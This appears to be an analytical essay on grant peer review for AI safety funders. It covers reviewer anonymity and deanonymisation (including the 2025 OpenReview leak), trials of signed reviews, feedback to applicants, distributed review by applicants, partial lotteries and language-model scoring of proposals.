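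Funders often ask people who know an applicant for a reference. The EA Infrastructure Fund manager guessed that the fund consulted an average of about three outsiders for each grant it approved. In a small subfield, several funders are likely to ask the same people.

Suppose one person in a subfield thinks poorly of a team, and four funders each consult two people from the subfield at random. If the subfield has five possible referees, there is a 52% chance that at least two of the funders will ask the critic. With fifty possible referees, the chance is about 1%. In the smaller subfield, the team could receive several rejections that trace back to one person, and reasonably but wrongly conclude that the field dislikes its work.

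An early rejection might also make later reviewers harsher. In *Prior and Prejudice* (Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues, 2020), 133 novice reviewers, mostly graduate students, each judged one of 19 machine-learning papers. Those told beforehand that a similar conference had rejected the paper scored it 0.78 points lower on a ten-point scale than those who weren't told (95% confidence interval 0.24 to 1.30). Both groups judged the same papers, so the difference came from the news of the rejection. Experienced grantmakers may be less easily swayed, and a rejected proposal may have real faults that justify caution.

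There appears to be no documented case in AI safety of one reference leading several funders to reject the same applicant. Such a case would be hard to detect, because referees usually speak in confidence and applicants rarely learn what they said. Open Philanthropy could describe its favourable review of MIRI without embarrassing anyone, but a funder would seldom publish a hostile reference about a small team. The lack of known cases is therefore only weak evidence that they are rare.

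Sometimes a single negative opinion should lead every funder to decline a grant. ARM Fund tries to avoid people who might commit academic fraud or create a hostile environment for research, and only one former colleague may know about such behaviour. A funder can investigate a specific allegation, but it can do much less with a remark that someone is "not very strong", especially if the remark is second-hand.

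### Giving the best judge the most weight

Some advisors' opinions should count more than others. Suppose a specialist's scores are typically off by 1 point, and three colleagues' scores by 3 points each, all independently. A plain average of the four is typically off by about 1.3 points, which is worse than the specialist's score alone. The best weighting gives the specialist 75% and divides the rest equally among the colleagues, which reduces the typical error slightly, from 1 point to about 0.9.

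This is a good argument for letting one person dominate when the funder knows who understands the subject best. A champion rule is different because it gives power to whoever is most enthusiastic. In alignment research, though, people disagree about who the best judges are. The winner of the wager on MIRI's funding said he had trusted MIRI, while his opponent relied on academic journals and leading figures in mathematics and philosophy. He said he had not put his own judgement above the experts'. A funder that gives 75% of the weight to the wrong specialist will do worse than one that averages its advisors' opinions.

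Three safeguards would let a funder give the specialist a large say without losing track of where its own opinions come from. The easiest is to have every reviewer write down a score before seeing anyone else's. Colleagues who read only the lead's report can't score independently, so at least one of them needs to read the application before the report. If reviewers later revise their scores, the funder should keep both versions. It can then recalculate the decision without any one reviewer's score and see how often the lead's view changed the others.

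Reviewers should also record their reasons, and whether they know something first-hand or heard it from another funder. A reviewer who read the proof and found a gap gives the funder separate evidence, while one who heard that two other funders passed may only be repeating an opinion the funder already has.

For large or contested grants, the funder can also pay for a second opinion from someone who did not train or work with the first reviewer and has not seen their verdict. The second reviewer will often know the subject less well, so the funder shouldn't automatically give both opinions the same weight. It should choose whom to ask before knowing what they think, and keep a record of everyone who answered, including those who were unimpressed.

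## Reviewer anonymity and candor among people who know each other

A second opinion helps a funder only if the reviewer writes what they think. In a small field, such candor can hurt the reviewer's career prospects, especially when the opinion is negative. Someone who tells a funder that a proposal on encoded reasoning is weak may apply for a job with its lead applicant next year, or find her on the panel that judges their own proposal. Funders usually try to protect reviewers by hiding their names. How well this works depends on who still knows the name and how many other people could have written the review.

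### Anonymous to whom

A reviewer can be anonymous to the applicant, the other reviewers, the funder or the public. If applicants don't know who reviewed them, they can't retaliate, and if the other reviewers don't know, they can't defer to a famous colleague. Hiding the name from the public protects the reviewer from attacks by strangers, but it also stops donors from checking for conflicts of interest. Funders rarely accept reviews from people who are anonymous even to them, because they couldn't tell whether the reviewer understands the method or is the applicant's rival. Anonymity to the funder makes more sense for complaints about the funder itself.

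Confidentiality is separate from anonymity because it concerns what the reviewer said. The NSF sends applicants the text of their reviews without the reviewers' names. The Survival and Flourishing Fund does roughly the opposite, publicly naming Recommenders who agree to it but not publishing their individual valuations. *The present and future of peer review* makes the same distinction for journals, between publishing reviews and telling authors who the reviewers were. According to *ML Researchers Support Openness in Peer Review* (2025), *Nature* announced in June 2025 that it would publish all reviews of the papers it prints, but anonymously.

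| Kind of opinion | Who knows who wrote it | Who can read it |
|---|---|---|
| Written review for the NSF | The NSF | The NSF, its panel and the applicant |
| Published outside review of MIRI's work (2016) | Open Philanthropy | Everyone |
| Private reference | The funder | The funder |
| Valuations by an unnamed Recommender | The fund and the other Recommenders | The fund and the other Recommenders |
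| Signed public report by a fund manager | Everyone | Everyone |

### Guessing who wrote a review

Suppose the encoded-reasoning team receives an unsigned review and can think of four people who might have written it, each with a 25% chance of being the author. The review contains a phrase that one of them, Priya, is three times as likely to use as any of the others. The chance that she wrote it is now 3 / (3 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 50%. A second, independent clue of the same strength, such as an objection she once raised at a workshop, raises it to 9 / (9 + 1 + 1 + 1), or 75%.

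| Possible reviewers | No clue | One clue | Two clues |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 25% | 50% | 75% |
| 20 | 5% | 14% | 32% |
| 400 | 0.25% | 0.7% | 2% |

Two clues that nearly identify a reviewer in a tiny subfield would reveal almost nothing in a large one. Applicants don't need proof to stop inviting a suspected reviewer to collaborate, and if their guess has a 50% chance of being right, they are just as likely to blame someone who didn't write the review. A reviewer who foresees this may soften even an anonymous review.

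*A multi-disciplinary perspective on emergent and future innovations in peer review* lists clues that can identify a reviewer, including their phrasing, prior knowledge of the research and the angle they take. The most useful comments are often the most revealing. If only two people know that a similar detector failed last year, a reviewer who mentions the failure has nearly identified themselves.

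Software can now find clues to a reviewer's identity that a person would miss. In *ECHO*, Wang and Luo (2026) collected 298 reviews from a publisher that prints reviewers' names, and removed the names and other direct clues. Their program compared each review with a median of 414 papers from the same broad research area, one of which the reviewer had written. It looked for similar technical content in each paper's abstract and in its authors' published replies to their own reviewers. It also compared the review's style with that of the replies, using features such as punctuation, hedges and sentence structure. A language model then reread the 20 best matches.

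The program ranked the reviewer's own paper first for 34.6% of the reviews, compared with 0.5% for random guessing. Running it on the whole set cost $2.74. A stronger language model raised the success rate to 56.4% but cost $143.

Wang and Luo also had an AI system paraphrase the reviews into neutral academic English, which reduced the success rate from 34.6% to 20.5%. Paraphrasing removed much of the personal style but almost none of the technical information. Reviewers can therefore disguise their writing style fairly easily, but their technical comments still reveal what they know.

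These rates may not carry over to grant review. The publisher covers many disciplines, so the candidates were probably easier to tell apart than specialists in one subfield would be. The method also requires public writing by each candidate, and the publisher's signed replies were unusually good samples of individual style. But applicants in a small field would have far fewer than 414 candidates to consider. *Large Language Models Threaten Double-blind Review* (2026) reports that even when the candidates were experts in closely related areas, language models correctly named the author of a short anonymised scientific text 42% of the time, compared with 11% for human researchers.

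### The OpenReview exposure of November 2025

Many AI conferences manage their reviews on a website called OpenReview. In November 2025 a fault in its software let outsiders find out who had written and reviewed papers at several of them, including ICLR, ICML, ACL and KDD, according to *Who Pays for Open Review?* (2026).

The fault especially affected ICLR, the International Conference on Learning Representations. Its organisers learned of the fault on the morning of 27 November, and OpenReview fixed it about an hour later. But someone had already collected the details of more than 10,000 papers, 45% of the conference's total, and was circulating them online. The details included the names of authors, reviewers and area chairs (researchers who oversee a paper's reviews and recommend a decision). The next morning the organisers found that one person had posted comments on 600 papers identifying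 their reviewers.

ICLR reported possible collusion between authors and reviewers, and said third parties had harassed, intimidated and offered bribes to several reviewers. In a later retrospective, it said reviewers had felt pressured to change their scores. Some people may have known about the fault since 11 November, so the organisers couldn't tell which changes during the discussion period were honest.

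The ICLR organizers stopped the discussion, restored all reviews and scores to what they had been before it began, and gave every paper a new area chair. They considered starting again with new reviewers but decided it would be too much work. They also banned the person who had shared the names widely, and rejected papers by community members who had taken part in collusion, threats or harassment.

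The relationship between reviewers' opinions and acceptances was similar to earlier years, which the organisers took as a sign that their approach had worked. This is reassuring about the conference as a whole, but it doesn't show that each paper got a fair decision. Restoring the old scores also erased honest changes of mind, although the new area chairs could still take the discussion into account.

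ACL Rolling Review (ARR), which handles papers for language-processing conferences, had fewer problems to fix after the OpenReview leak. It found nine papers whose area chair or senior area chair had been exposed. *Statement from ARR and EACL 2026 Organizers re OpenReview data leakage* (2025) explains that ARR replaced these chairs, partly to reduce the risk of retaliation for a negative recommendation, though it had no evidence that the papers' authors had looked up the names. ARR also promised new reviewers for resubmitted papers if the earlier reviewers' names had leaked.

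ACL warned that anyone who used or shared the leaked names could be banned for several years, and NeurIPS's *Reaffirming our Code of Conduct* threatened its maximum penalties for retaliation. NeurIPS's *Supporting Our Community’s Infrastructure* (2025) announced a $500,000 donation to OpenReview, partly for security. According to *To Our Reviewers* (2025), ICML doubled its own donation to OpenReview to pay for more staff, security audits and rewards for people who report faults. ICML also offered free registration to more of its best reviewers.

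The episode shows that exposing reviewers can quickly lead to pressure on them. It is weaker evidence of how often disappointed authors retaliate against reviewers, because the organisers didn't publish a count of cases and said that many came from outside the ICLR community. The remedies would also be hard to copy in a small field. ICLR had 18,054 reviewers and could find new area chairs overnight, whereas a funder with three independent specialists in encoded reasoning would have nobody to replace them with.

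### Trials of signed reviews

Medical journals have tested whether reviewers write differently when they have to sign their reviews. *Effect of open peer review on quality of reviews* (van Rooyen, Godlee and colleagues, 1999) describes a trial at the *BMJ*, a general medical journal. The researchers invited two reviewers for each of 125 papers and asked one of the two, chosen at random, to let the paper's authors know their name. Two editors then rated the quality of every review without knowing which reviewers had agreed to be named.

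A psychiatry journal ran a similar trial, published in 2000. The editor asked 322 reviewers to take part, and 245 agreed. Each time one of them received a paper, the journal randomly decided whether to tell the authors the reviewer's name. The trial produced 358 reviews.

The *BMJ* later tested the effect of publicity on reviewers who already signed their reports to authors. *Effect on peer review of telling reviewers that their signed reviews might be posted* (van Rooyen, Delamothe and Evans, 2010) describes a trial of 471 papers in which some reviewers were told that their signed report might also appear on the journal's website. Because all the reviewers signed, the trial did not measure the effect of signing.

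| | *BMJ*, 1999: signed / anonymous | Psychiatry journal, 2000: signed / anonymous | *BMJ*, 2010: possibly public / authors only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of the review (1 to 5) | 3.09 / 3.06 | 3.35 / 3.14 | Differed by 0.04 |
| Courtesy (1 to 5) | — | 4.51 / 4.27 | — |
| Recommendation | Publish: 56% / 51% | Reject: 18% / 33% | Accept: 62% / 57% |
| Time spent | Similar | 2.05 / 1.65 hours | 182 / 157 minutes |
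| Unwilling to take part | 35% / 23% | 24% refused or didn't reply | 55% refused |

Signing did not make the reviews worse by these measures. The psychiatry journal's signed reviews were slightly better and more courteous, though the difference in quality was about half the minimum its editors had decided in advance would matter. But signing made reviewers harder to recruit. In the 1999 trial, 35% of those asked to reveal their names declined to review, compared with 23% of the others. The 55% refusal rate in the later *BMJ* trial is not comparable, because those people refused before they knew which group they would be in.

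The most important result for a funder is that signed reviewers at the psychiatry journal recommended rejection about half as often as anonymous ones. Suppose a funder turns down any proposal that at least one of two independent reviewers wants to reject. At the journal's rates, it would turn down 55% of proposals with anonymous reviewers but only 33% with signed ones. At the *BMJ*, the reviewers with more exposure were also slightly more favourable in both trials, but those differences could easily be due to chance.

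There are several reasons to expect a larger effect in AI safety. A doctor who reviews for a general medical journal will rarely have their next grant judged by someone whose paper they reviewed. The *BMJ* asked reviewers and authors to report any trouble that open review caused, and received one report in nearly five years. Van Rooyen and colleagues thought this might be partly because feuds are less likely in a field as wide as general medicine than in a small research community. They and their predecessors in 1999 urged small specialist journals to run their own trials. Recommendations changed more at the psychiatry journal, the more specialised of the two, but one trial can't show that specialisation was the cause.

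The reviewers most afraid of signing could also stay out of these trials, and everyone in the psychiatry trial had agreed in advance to sign. A large journal can replace reviewers who refuse, but if one of the three encoded-reasoning specialists refuses, the funder loses a third of its independent expertise. If she reluctantly agrees, her review may be more guarded than those in the trials.

Quality scores may miss that kind of caution because the raters judged whether comments were constructive and well supported, not whether they were correct. A polite, detailed review that left out the failed detector could score well. *The academic impact of Open Science* mentions a theoretical model in which revealing names makes peer review worse when reviewers compete with one another and care a lot about status. The model's creators called its results highly hypothetical, but those conditions are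 common in a small field where researchers compete for the same few grants.

### What AI safety funders have done

When Open Philanthropy assessed MIRI in 2016, it published reviews without naming any of the twelve reviewers. Soares could still answer the criticisms publicly, one excerpt at a time, so MIRI could correct mistakes without the reviewers having to identify themselves.

Anonymity protected the four technical advisors less than the eight outside reviewers, because the funder had named its advisors publicly and the reviews were labelled as internal or external. One internal reviewer agrees with Paul Christiano's view of a technical question. Christiano was one of the four advisors and probably didn't write that review, which leaves three likely candidates. The outside reviewers came from a much larger pool, so they could be blunter at less risk. But the professor who thought MIRI's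 researchers lacked a feel for computer science probably had little to fear from MIRI, so the remark is weak evidence that anonymity produced the candor.

Recommenders at the Survival and Flourishing Fund choose whether the public learns their names. They may also publish their valuations if they hide the identities of colleagues who want to stay anonymous. The fund admits that this could make it easier to work out what those colleagues thought, and discourages people from trying. The risk is greatest on a small track. In 2024, two of the three Recommenders on the Freedom Track were named. If both had published their valuations, a reader could have compared them with the track's grants and made a fair guess at the third person's opinions, but not their name.

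The fund's asterisks protect critics more completely. The Charter Cities Institute could see that its 2024 recommendation had drawn two public objections, but not who had made them or why. A Recommender can therefore object with almost no personal consequences, but the institute had nothing specific to answer or correct.

Private references hide the referee's name and comments from the applicant. A former colleague can tell a grantmaker that the lead applicant tends to abandon projects, which few people would put in a signed review. But the applicant can't reply if the claim is false or out of date. A funder can reduce this problem without exposing the referee by looking for other evidence, for example by asking every applicant what became of their last two projects.

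### Public reports at the Long-Term Future Fund

The Long-Term Future Fund used to publish detailed reports in which named managers explained their grants, sometimes including their doubts. For a 2019 grant to a PhD student, for example, the recommending manager openly doubted the student's line of research. Donors could follow this reasoning and later compare it with the results.

To save managers' time, the fund stopped requiring these reports and published a database of grants instead. The fund's chair hoped that managers would still write reports voluntarily, but few did, and the chair later thought it should have been obvious that they wouldn't without active encouragement. The fund also stopped requiring every grant to be public, which the chair believed had brought in better applications.

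The chair described this as a choice between contributing to the community's shared knowledge and making more good grants, and preferred the second. Several people told the chair they were disappointed. The reasons given for the change were about time and access to good projects, so it is not evidence that signed criticism had harmed the managers. It does show that public explanations can disappear when writing them takes time away from reading applications.

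### Why rejected applicants get little feedback

In 2022 Linchuan Zhang, then a guest manager at the Long-Term Future Fund, explained why he seldom gave rejected applicants detailed feedback, although he enjoyed giving it and considered it a basic sign of respect. In *Some unfun lessons I learned as a junior grantmaker*, he says that when he rejects a project after seriously considering it, the reason is usually that the applicant doesn't seem right for it. He may doubt the person's general competence or their skills for that particular project, or the fund may have assessed them badly. Telling a stranger any of this is awkward, and it is harder if the two will meet at the next conference.

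Zhang also thought that brief feedback could do harm. Applicants may drop a good plan because they give too much weight to a funder's offhand opinion when it comes with money. Improving someone's plans usually takes careful attention and several follow-up calls, and it rarely turns a rejected proposal into an excellent one. He therefore expected to do more good by spending the time on other grants. He added that a grantmaker who judges proposals poorly would probably give poor advice as well.

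Even short replies take a lot of time in total. AISI's Alignment Project rejected about 740 applications in its first round. Spending half an hour on feedback for each would have taken 370 hours, more than nine weeks of full-time work for one person.

In *What I didn’t expect about being a funder*, a grantmaker in animal welfare writes that he finds it emotionally difficult to keep rejecting people who work hard for a good cause, especially when they are friends. He would like to call applicants and explain why their work isn't a good fit, but rarely has time.

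Silence also misleads applicants. Zhang often heard rumours that the Long-Term Future Fund didn't support a certain subject or region, when the people who had applied usually just hadn't convinced it. A few false rumours could discourage a strong team from applying. The encoded-reasoning team might likewise conclude that the funder dislikes its subject, when the objection was that nobody on the team had trained a large model.

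Zhang's argument is convincing for the weakest applications, but less so for those that nearly succeeded. Reviewers have usually written down the main objection to these, and passing on a sentence or two takes little effort. A specific, checkable objection, such as that the detector needs a stronger comparison, is also less awkward to send than an opinion about someone's ability. Funders could give that kind of feedback only to finalists, which would have meant 41 teams in AISI's first round.

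### Why grantees rarely criticise funders

People can also be afraid to speak frankly to grantmakers. The animal welfare grantmaker noticed soon after starting the job that people agreed with him more, listened more attentively and laughed at his jokes. More of them wanted to catch up or get his opinion on their work. He suspected some were doing this without realising it, and worried that it would inflate his opinion of his own ideas.

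He also seemed to hear bad news about organisations from other funders, friends or other nonprofits, and not from the organisations themselves. Their reluctance to share it may be partly mistaken. He says he trusts an organisation more when it admits a problem, and he has seen leaders gain respect among funders by closing projects that weren't working. But a grantee can't know whether its own funder will react this way, and its staff's salaries may depend on that reaction.

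Grantees in AI safety have similar reasons to be careful, because Coefficient Giving supplies so much of the money. Much of the open criticism in earlier sections came from people with less to lose. The former director of the Center for AI Policy published his complaints after his group ran out of money. The post about funders' lack of vetting capacity in 2019 was anonymous. A Long-Term Future Fund manager said after leaving that money was moving mostly within existing social circles with little supervision. These cases don't show how many current grantees keep complaints to themselves.

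A funder that asks its grantees for feedback under their own names should expect mostly praise. It could instead pay an outside organisation to collect anonymous comments from many grantees and report only points that several of them made. Hiding names from the funder makes sense in this case because the funder is the party that could retaliate.

### Names or no names

Anonymity lets junior researchers criticise senior ones, and protects reviewers who need favours from the applicant. It also makes reviewers easier to recruit, judging by the 1999 trial by van Rooyen and colleagues. But an unnamed reviewer can hold back a competitor's work, or praise a friend's, with little risk to their reputation. Van Rooyen and colleagues thought that the ethical case for open review, especially its accountability, outweighed its practical drawbacks. Naming reviewers also gives them public credit for their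 work and lets outsiders spot conflicts of interest they haven't disclosed.

The argument for signed reviews works better for a large medical journal than for a small research field. If signing leads the only specialist to leave out a proposal's fatal flaw, the funder can hold the reviewer accountable, but the review isn't worth much. Most of the benefits of names remain if only the funder knows them. The funder can still check ties to the applicant, compare a reviewer's past predictions with what happened, and stop asking someone who is careless or unfair. But this doesn't let outsiders check the funder. If a grantmaker always consults the same three friends, only someone outside the funder is likely to object.

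Funders in a small field should therefore, by default, hide reviewers' names from applicants but require reviewers to identify themselves to the funder. Donors and applicants have a stronger claim to know who makes or signs off the final decision, because those people control someone else's money. The Survival and Flourishing Fund blurs this distinction by making it optional to name its Recommenders, who both give opinions and direct money.

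### Middle courses

Even if only the funder knows a reviewer's name, several people at the funder may be able to look it up, and one of them may be the applicant's friend. A funder could restrict access to reviewers' names, much as the Long-Term Future Fund kept its evaluation documents from recused managers. It can also limit the damage from a breach by storing reviewers' names separately from proposals and reviews. In January 2026 an attacker downloaded about 500 conference papers from HotCRP, a peer review website, but HotCRP's *Security notice 202601* (2026) says the attack gave no access to reviewers' identities.

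A grantmaker can write a single summary of the objections in their own words instead of forwarding separate reviews. This hides each reviewer's style and makes it harder to link one objection to another. Two clues that together point strongly to Priya are less useful if the team doesn't know that the same person supplied both. But the technical content remains, as it did in the paraphrased reviews in Wang and Luo's experiment, so the grantmaker should ask the reviewer before passing on a fact that only one or two people know. A summary also fails to hide individual opinions when all the reviewers agree. If a funder tells an applicant that all three reviewers were negative, an applicant who can guess the three names knows what each of them thought.

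Another option is to reveal names after a delay. Waiting until after the decision would prevent the kind of pressure that ICLR's reviewers faced while their scores could still change. It would do little to prevent retaliation, because the reviewer and the applicant may work in the same subfield for decades, so a reviewer who expects to be named in two years has almost as much reason to be cautious.

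Delay works better for the text of a review. Once a project has ended, a funder could publish the unsigned reviews with the applicant's permission, and anyone could compare the reviewers' predictions with the results. Some evidence suggests that reviewers would accept this. *The effect of publishing peer review reports on referee behavior* (Bravo, Grimaldo and colleagues, 2019) studied 18,525 reviews at five journals and found that publishing the reports did not significantly reduce willingness to review. Those reviewers were not judging colleagues' grant proposals, so a funder would need to try this on a few projects first.

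A funder can also publish a yearly list of its reviewers without saying who reviewed what. This gives reviewers credit and lets outsiders see whether they all come from the same few organisations. But if only one of forty listed reviewers specialises in encoded reasoning, applicants in that area can guess who read their proposal. To make this harder, the funder can combine several years into one list or leave out reviewers who ask, though the list is then less complete.

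Finally, a review form can have one box for comments that the applicant may see and another for the funder alone. The psychiatry journal asked reviewers in its trial not to send separate confidential comments to the editor, so the trial doesn't show whether signed reviewers would have been franker in such comments. A worried specialist could mention the failed detector in the confidential box. But the funder could also reject a team for a reason the team never sees, so it should look for a way to put the substance of any decisive objection to the applicants before deciding.

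## Ways to get more judgement from few reviewers

Funders in other fields have coped with a shortage of reviewers by training beginners, bringing in outside experts, making applicants review one another, drawing lots and using AI. AI safety funders have published almost no results on these methods, so most of the evidence below comes from larger fields.

### Training new reviewers

Coefficient Giving's technical AI safety team takes on trainees through MATS, and they co-lead grant investigations with a mentor. A course on the basics of AI safety grantmaking was also in preparation in 2026. Advocates of such programmes argue that outsiders can't learn the job by reading, because funders keep most of their reasoning in private documents. Neither programme has published evidence on how well its trainees judge proposals.

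The most encouraging trial, from public health, tested a short training video with 75 professors, who scored proposal summaries on the US National Institutes of Health scale (Sattler, McKnight and colleagues, 2015, *Grant Peer Review*). According to *What do we know about grant peer review in the health sciences?*, inter-rater reliability rose from 0.61 to 0.89.

A funder shouldn't expect a gain like this on real proposals. Reviewers who learned the scale could agree on the summaries because each had a correct score, but real proposals don't have one. In the Norwegian data described earlier, differences in harshness also caused very little of the disagreement. The benefits of training can wear off too. *What works for peer review and decision-making in research funding* describes a *BMJ* trial in which reviewers who used a self-taught course found more errors in papers, but the improvement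 didn't last.

An apprenticeship teaches more than a video can, including which lines of research have already failed. But it takes time from senior grantmakers, who are the scarcest reviewers. A trainee who spends months with one mentor may also pick up the mentor's opinions about research, which would make the trainee's reviews less useful as a second opinion.

Small trial budgets need less supervision. Replying to lukeprog, one commenter proposed starting people with very small grants or part-time work and giving larger budgets to those who do well. But it is hard to tell who has done well. Manifund lists 331 grants by 22 regrantors, or about 15 each. Suppose half of one regrantor's grants turn out well on average, and 40% of another's. After 15 grants each, the better judge would have more successes only about 64% of the time. A funder would therefore have to look at the regrantors' reasoning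 as well as their results. The same commenter suggested recruiting people with strong forecasting records, who at least have made many predictions that have already been checked.

### Borrowing reviewers

Small countries often send proposals abroad for review because experts at home are likely to know the applicants. Technopolis' *Review of Peer Review* (2023), a study for the UK's main public research funder, lists international assessors as one method a funder can use. Using reviewers from abroad helps most when each country has its own group of experts. AI safety researchers in London and Berkeley work on the same problems and often work together, so a funder gains more from reviewers in other disciplines than from reviewers in other countries.

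The funder could ask someone who studies steganography, the hiding of messages in innocent-looking text or images, to review the encoded-reasoning proposal. That person could judge whether the detector is statistically sound, and has probably never met the team. They would be less able to judge whether a language model is likely to develop a hidden code on its own.

Some evidence on outsiders comes from ALMA, a large radio telescope in Chile, where astronomers compete for observing time. In *Distributed Peer Review at ALMA* (Carpenter and Corvillón, 2026), 228 reviewers rated other people's written comments without knowing who wrote them. Comments from reviewers who had said they knew little or nothing about a proposal's topic were rated about as highly as those from specialists. These outsiders were still astronomers, though, and, as in the journal trials, a good rating doesn't show that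 a review was correct.

Outsiders may also be more generous. In the medical school experiment described earlier, reviewers whose expertise was furthest from a proposal's topic gave the highest scores. Thelwall, Pride and colleagues (2026) point out in *Scoring Grant Applications with Large Language Models* that a proposal therefore has an advantage if nobody with direct expertise reads it. A funder can limit this advantage by giving every proposal the same mix of reviewers, such as one specialist and two outsiders.

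Specialists can't settle which of two proposals on different subjects is better. Stafford argues in *Distributed Peer Review* that sending each proposal to its own specialists only postpones that comparison, since nobody has read both. Outsiders who read many proposals can help compare them even if they can't check every method.

### Applicants as reviewers

In distributed review, each applicant agrees to review some of the other applications. Merrifield and Saari proposed this for astronomy in *Telescope time without tears* (2009), after one of them had received 113 telescope applications to assess. The number of reviewers grows with the number of applications, and applicants who don't finish their reviews lose their chance of an award.

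ALMA adopted the method for most proposals in 2021. It had previously used 158 panel members, who each assessed about 100 proposals. Now about 1,100 people rank ten each, without a meeting. Carpenter and Corvillón found that two reviewers put the same pair of proposals in the same order 56–57% of the time, compared with 50% for random ranking. ALMA's old panels had done no better before their discussions, which raised agreement to 63–71%.

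The observatory began hiding applicants' names at the same time, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of distributed review. Fellow reviewers rated 54% of the reviews as high quality and 10% as low quality. At that rate, an applicant who receives ten reviews has about a 65% chance of getting at least one low-quality one. Students did about as well as senior astronomers.

*Applicants as Reviewers* (Butters, Benson Marshall and colleagues, 2025) compares panel review with distributed review by applicants. The Volkswagen Foundation, a German research charity, used both methods on the same 140 proposals in the humanities and social sciences, with 323 applicants taking part in the distributed review. The applicants chose ten proposals and the panel chose eleven, with three in common. Choosing at random would have produced an overlap of about one.

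The applicants' choices were also unstable. When the researchers repeatedly resampled the reviews, an average of only 5.5 of the ten winners kept their places. Differences between proposals accounted for about 9% of the variation in scores, so one reviewer's score had a reliability of about 0.09. Each proposal had about ten reviews, and by the formula given earlier, their average would have a reliability of only about 0.5. Distributed review can make up for weak individual judgements, but it needs many reviews of each proposal to do so.

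This also takes more time in total. RoRI's *Democratising funding evaluation can slash the time it takes*, a summary from the institute that ran the evaluation, says each reviewer spent about 60% less time reading than a panel member did. But each proposal received at least three times as much attention. If the 800 teams that applied to AISI's Alignment Project had each written eight reviews at two hours per review, reviewing would have taken 12,800 hours, compared with 4,800 for three reviews per proposal. Most of those hours would have come from teams that didn't win a grant.

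Distributed review can still speed up decisions, because the funder doesn't have to recruit reviewers. UK Research and Innovation (UKRI), the country's main public research funder, tried it on fellowships of up to £250,000 for studying how AI affects science. UKRI's *International fellowships to explore AI's impact on science* says each applicant reviewed eight to ten proposals. The pilot cut the time from deadline to decision by 53–65%, according to Times Higher Education's *UKRI to accelerate research grant funding decisions*. UKRI is now extending the method to more of its popular calls.

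#### Marking down rivals

Applicants who review competitors' proposals may improve their own chances by giving low scores. Stafford found no sign of this in the Volkswagen trial, where many reviewers gave rivals the highest score. The foundation also ranked proposals by a trimmed average, which leaves out extreme scores to limit the damage one reviewer can do. But Stafford thinks applicants' fear that others will game the scores can be a problem even if nobody does.

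UKRI's *Transformative Sustainable AI Technologies* (2026) sets rules for an AI research call that are meant to remove applicants' incentive to score rivals low. Applications are split into two pools, and applicants review only the pool they aren't in, so their scores can't affect their own ranking. No two applicants may review each other. Moderators can reject unjustified reviews, and an applicant who repeatedly gives low scores without good reasons may lose their place in the competition.

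These rules work less well when there are few specialists. In the first section's example, four people who understood encoded reasoning couldn't review the team's proposal because they had competing ones. Distributed review would let all four review it if the funder put the team in one pool and the four rivals in the other. But the rivals couldn't review one another, because they would share a pool, and the team couldn't review anyone who had reviewed it. Only people outside the subject would therefore review the rivals' proposals. Anonymity would also be weaker, because the team would know that its reviewers had applied in the same round.

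#### Leaking ideas

Applicants also see their competitors' unpublished plans. The Volkswagen Foundation's list of possible problems includes "theft of ideas" (Denecke 2025, *An experiment with Distributed Peer Review*). UKRI requires reviewers to keep proposals confidential and delete any copies. A rule like this can deter reviewers from copying text, but it is much harder to show that a rival changed direction after reading a good idea.

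The people best able to judge the proposal for the encoded-reasoning detector could also build it before the applicants do. That risk matters more to the applicants than to a charitable funder, which may not mind who does the work. But researchers who expect reviewers to take their best ideas will leave those ideas out of their proposals, which gives reviewers less to judge. A funder could ask applicants which competitors should not see their plans, though in a tiny subfield that might exclude every specialist.

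### Partial lotteries

A partial lottery draws only from proposals that reviewers consider good enough to fund. Near the cutoff, small differences in score mean very little. If the average of three reviews has a reliability of 0.43, as estimated earlier, and scores and merit follow a bell curve, a proposal whose average is a fifth of a standard deviation above another's is the better one only about 55% of the time. With a difference of a whole standard deviation, this rises to 73%, so drawing lots between the two would waste useful information.

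The Swiss National Science Foundation draws lots only to break ties, according to SmartyGrants' *Grantmaking in the AI age*. Since 2022, the British Academy, which funds the humanities and social sciences, has used a lottery to award grants of about £10,000. Its fellows check whether each application meets a quality threshold, and the Academy draws the winners from the roughly 60% that do.

British Academy's *Partial randomisation trial extended after diversity of applicants and award holders increases* (2025) gives the results of the first three years:

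| | Before the lottery | After |
|---|---|---|
| Applications per round | About 600 | Over 1,100 in the latest round |
| Asian or Asian British researchers: share of applications / awards | 13% / 11% | 19% / 17% |
| Black or Black British researchers: share of applications / awards | 3% / 2% | 4% / 3% |
| Awards outside Oxford, Cambridge and London | 85% | 87% |

Most of the change seems to come from who applied. Asian researchers' share of awards was 85% of their share of applications before the lottery and only slightly higher, at 89%, after it. The academy didn't run the old system alongside the new one, so other changes over the period may also have had an effect.

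The academy wanted to reduce the burden on assessors, who no longer have to rank the good applications. But they still have to read every application, and there are now nearly twice as many. Rejected applicants seem to accept the outcome more readily, which is an unexpected benefit according to the academy's chief executive in Times Higher Education's *Grants awarded by lottery popular with minority, junior scholars* (2025).

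In AI safety, a lottery could stop one advisor's mild preference from settling a close decision, and a grantmaker couldn't use it to favour a friend. But people would still decide which proposals enter the draw, and their friendships and favourite theories could still influence that choice. If they think mathematical approaches are hopeless, they will reject those proposals before the draw. They also have to exclude research that could do harm before the draw, because the draw itself is random.

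Stafford doesn't think unreliable scores are enough reason to give up on ranking. He would also consider improving how reviewers judge proposals, for example by asking them only to identify projects with critical flaws, which they might agree on more easily. This approach would suit a lottery too, since it gives reviewers a clear reason to exclude a proposal from the draw.

### AI assistance

Language models can read a thousand proposals in the time a person needs for a few. Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 applications to two UK funders. The best was Gemma 3 27B, a fairly small model that anyone can download. The researchers asked it to score each proposal ten times with different wording and averaged the scores.

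| Comparison | Correlation |
|---|---|
| Model with an individual outside reviewer | 0.19 |
| Two outside reviewers with each other | 0.24 |
| Model with an individual panel member | 0.14 |
| Two panel members with each other | 0.38 |

The model therefore predicted an outside reviewer's score almost as well as another reviewer did, but was much worse at predicting a panel member's. Panel members had an advantage because they read the outside reviews before scoring. Choosing between two proposals by the model's score would match the reviewers' average ranking 57–61% of the time, only slightly more often than a coin toss.

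The model received only two sections of each proposal and had to run offline on the funder's computers. It is also far weaker than the best models of late 2026, which might do better. But a model that matched the reviewers perfectly would also reproduce their prejudices.

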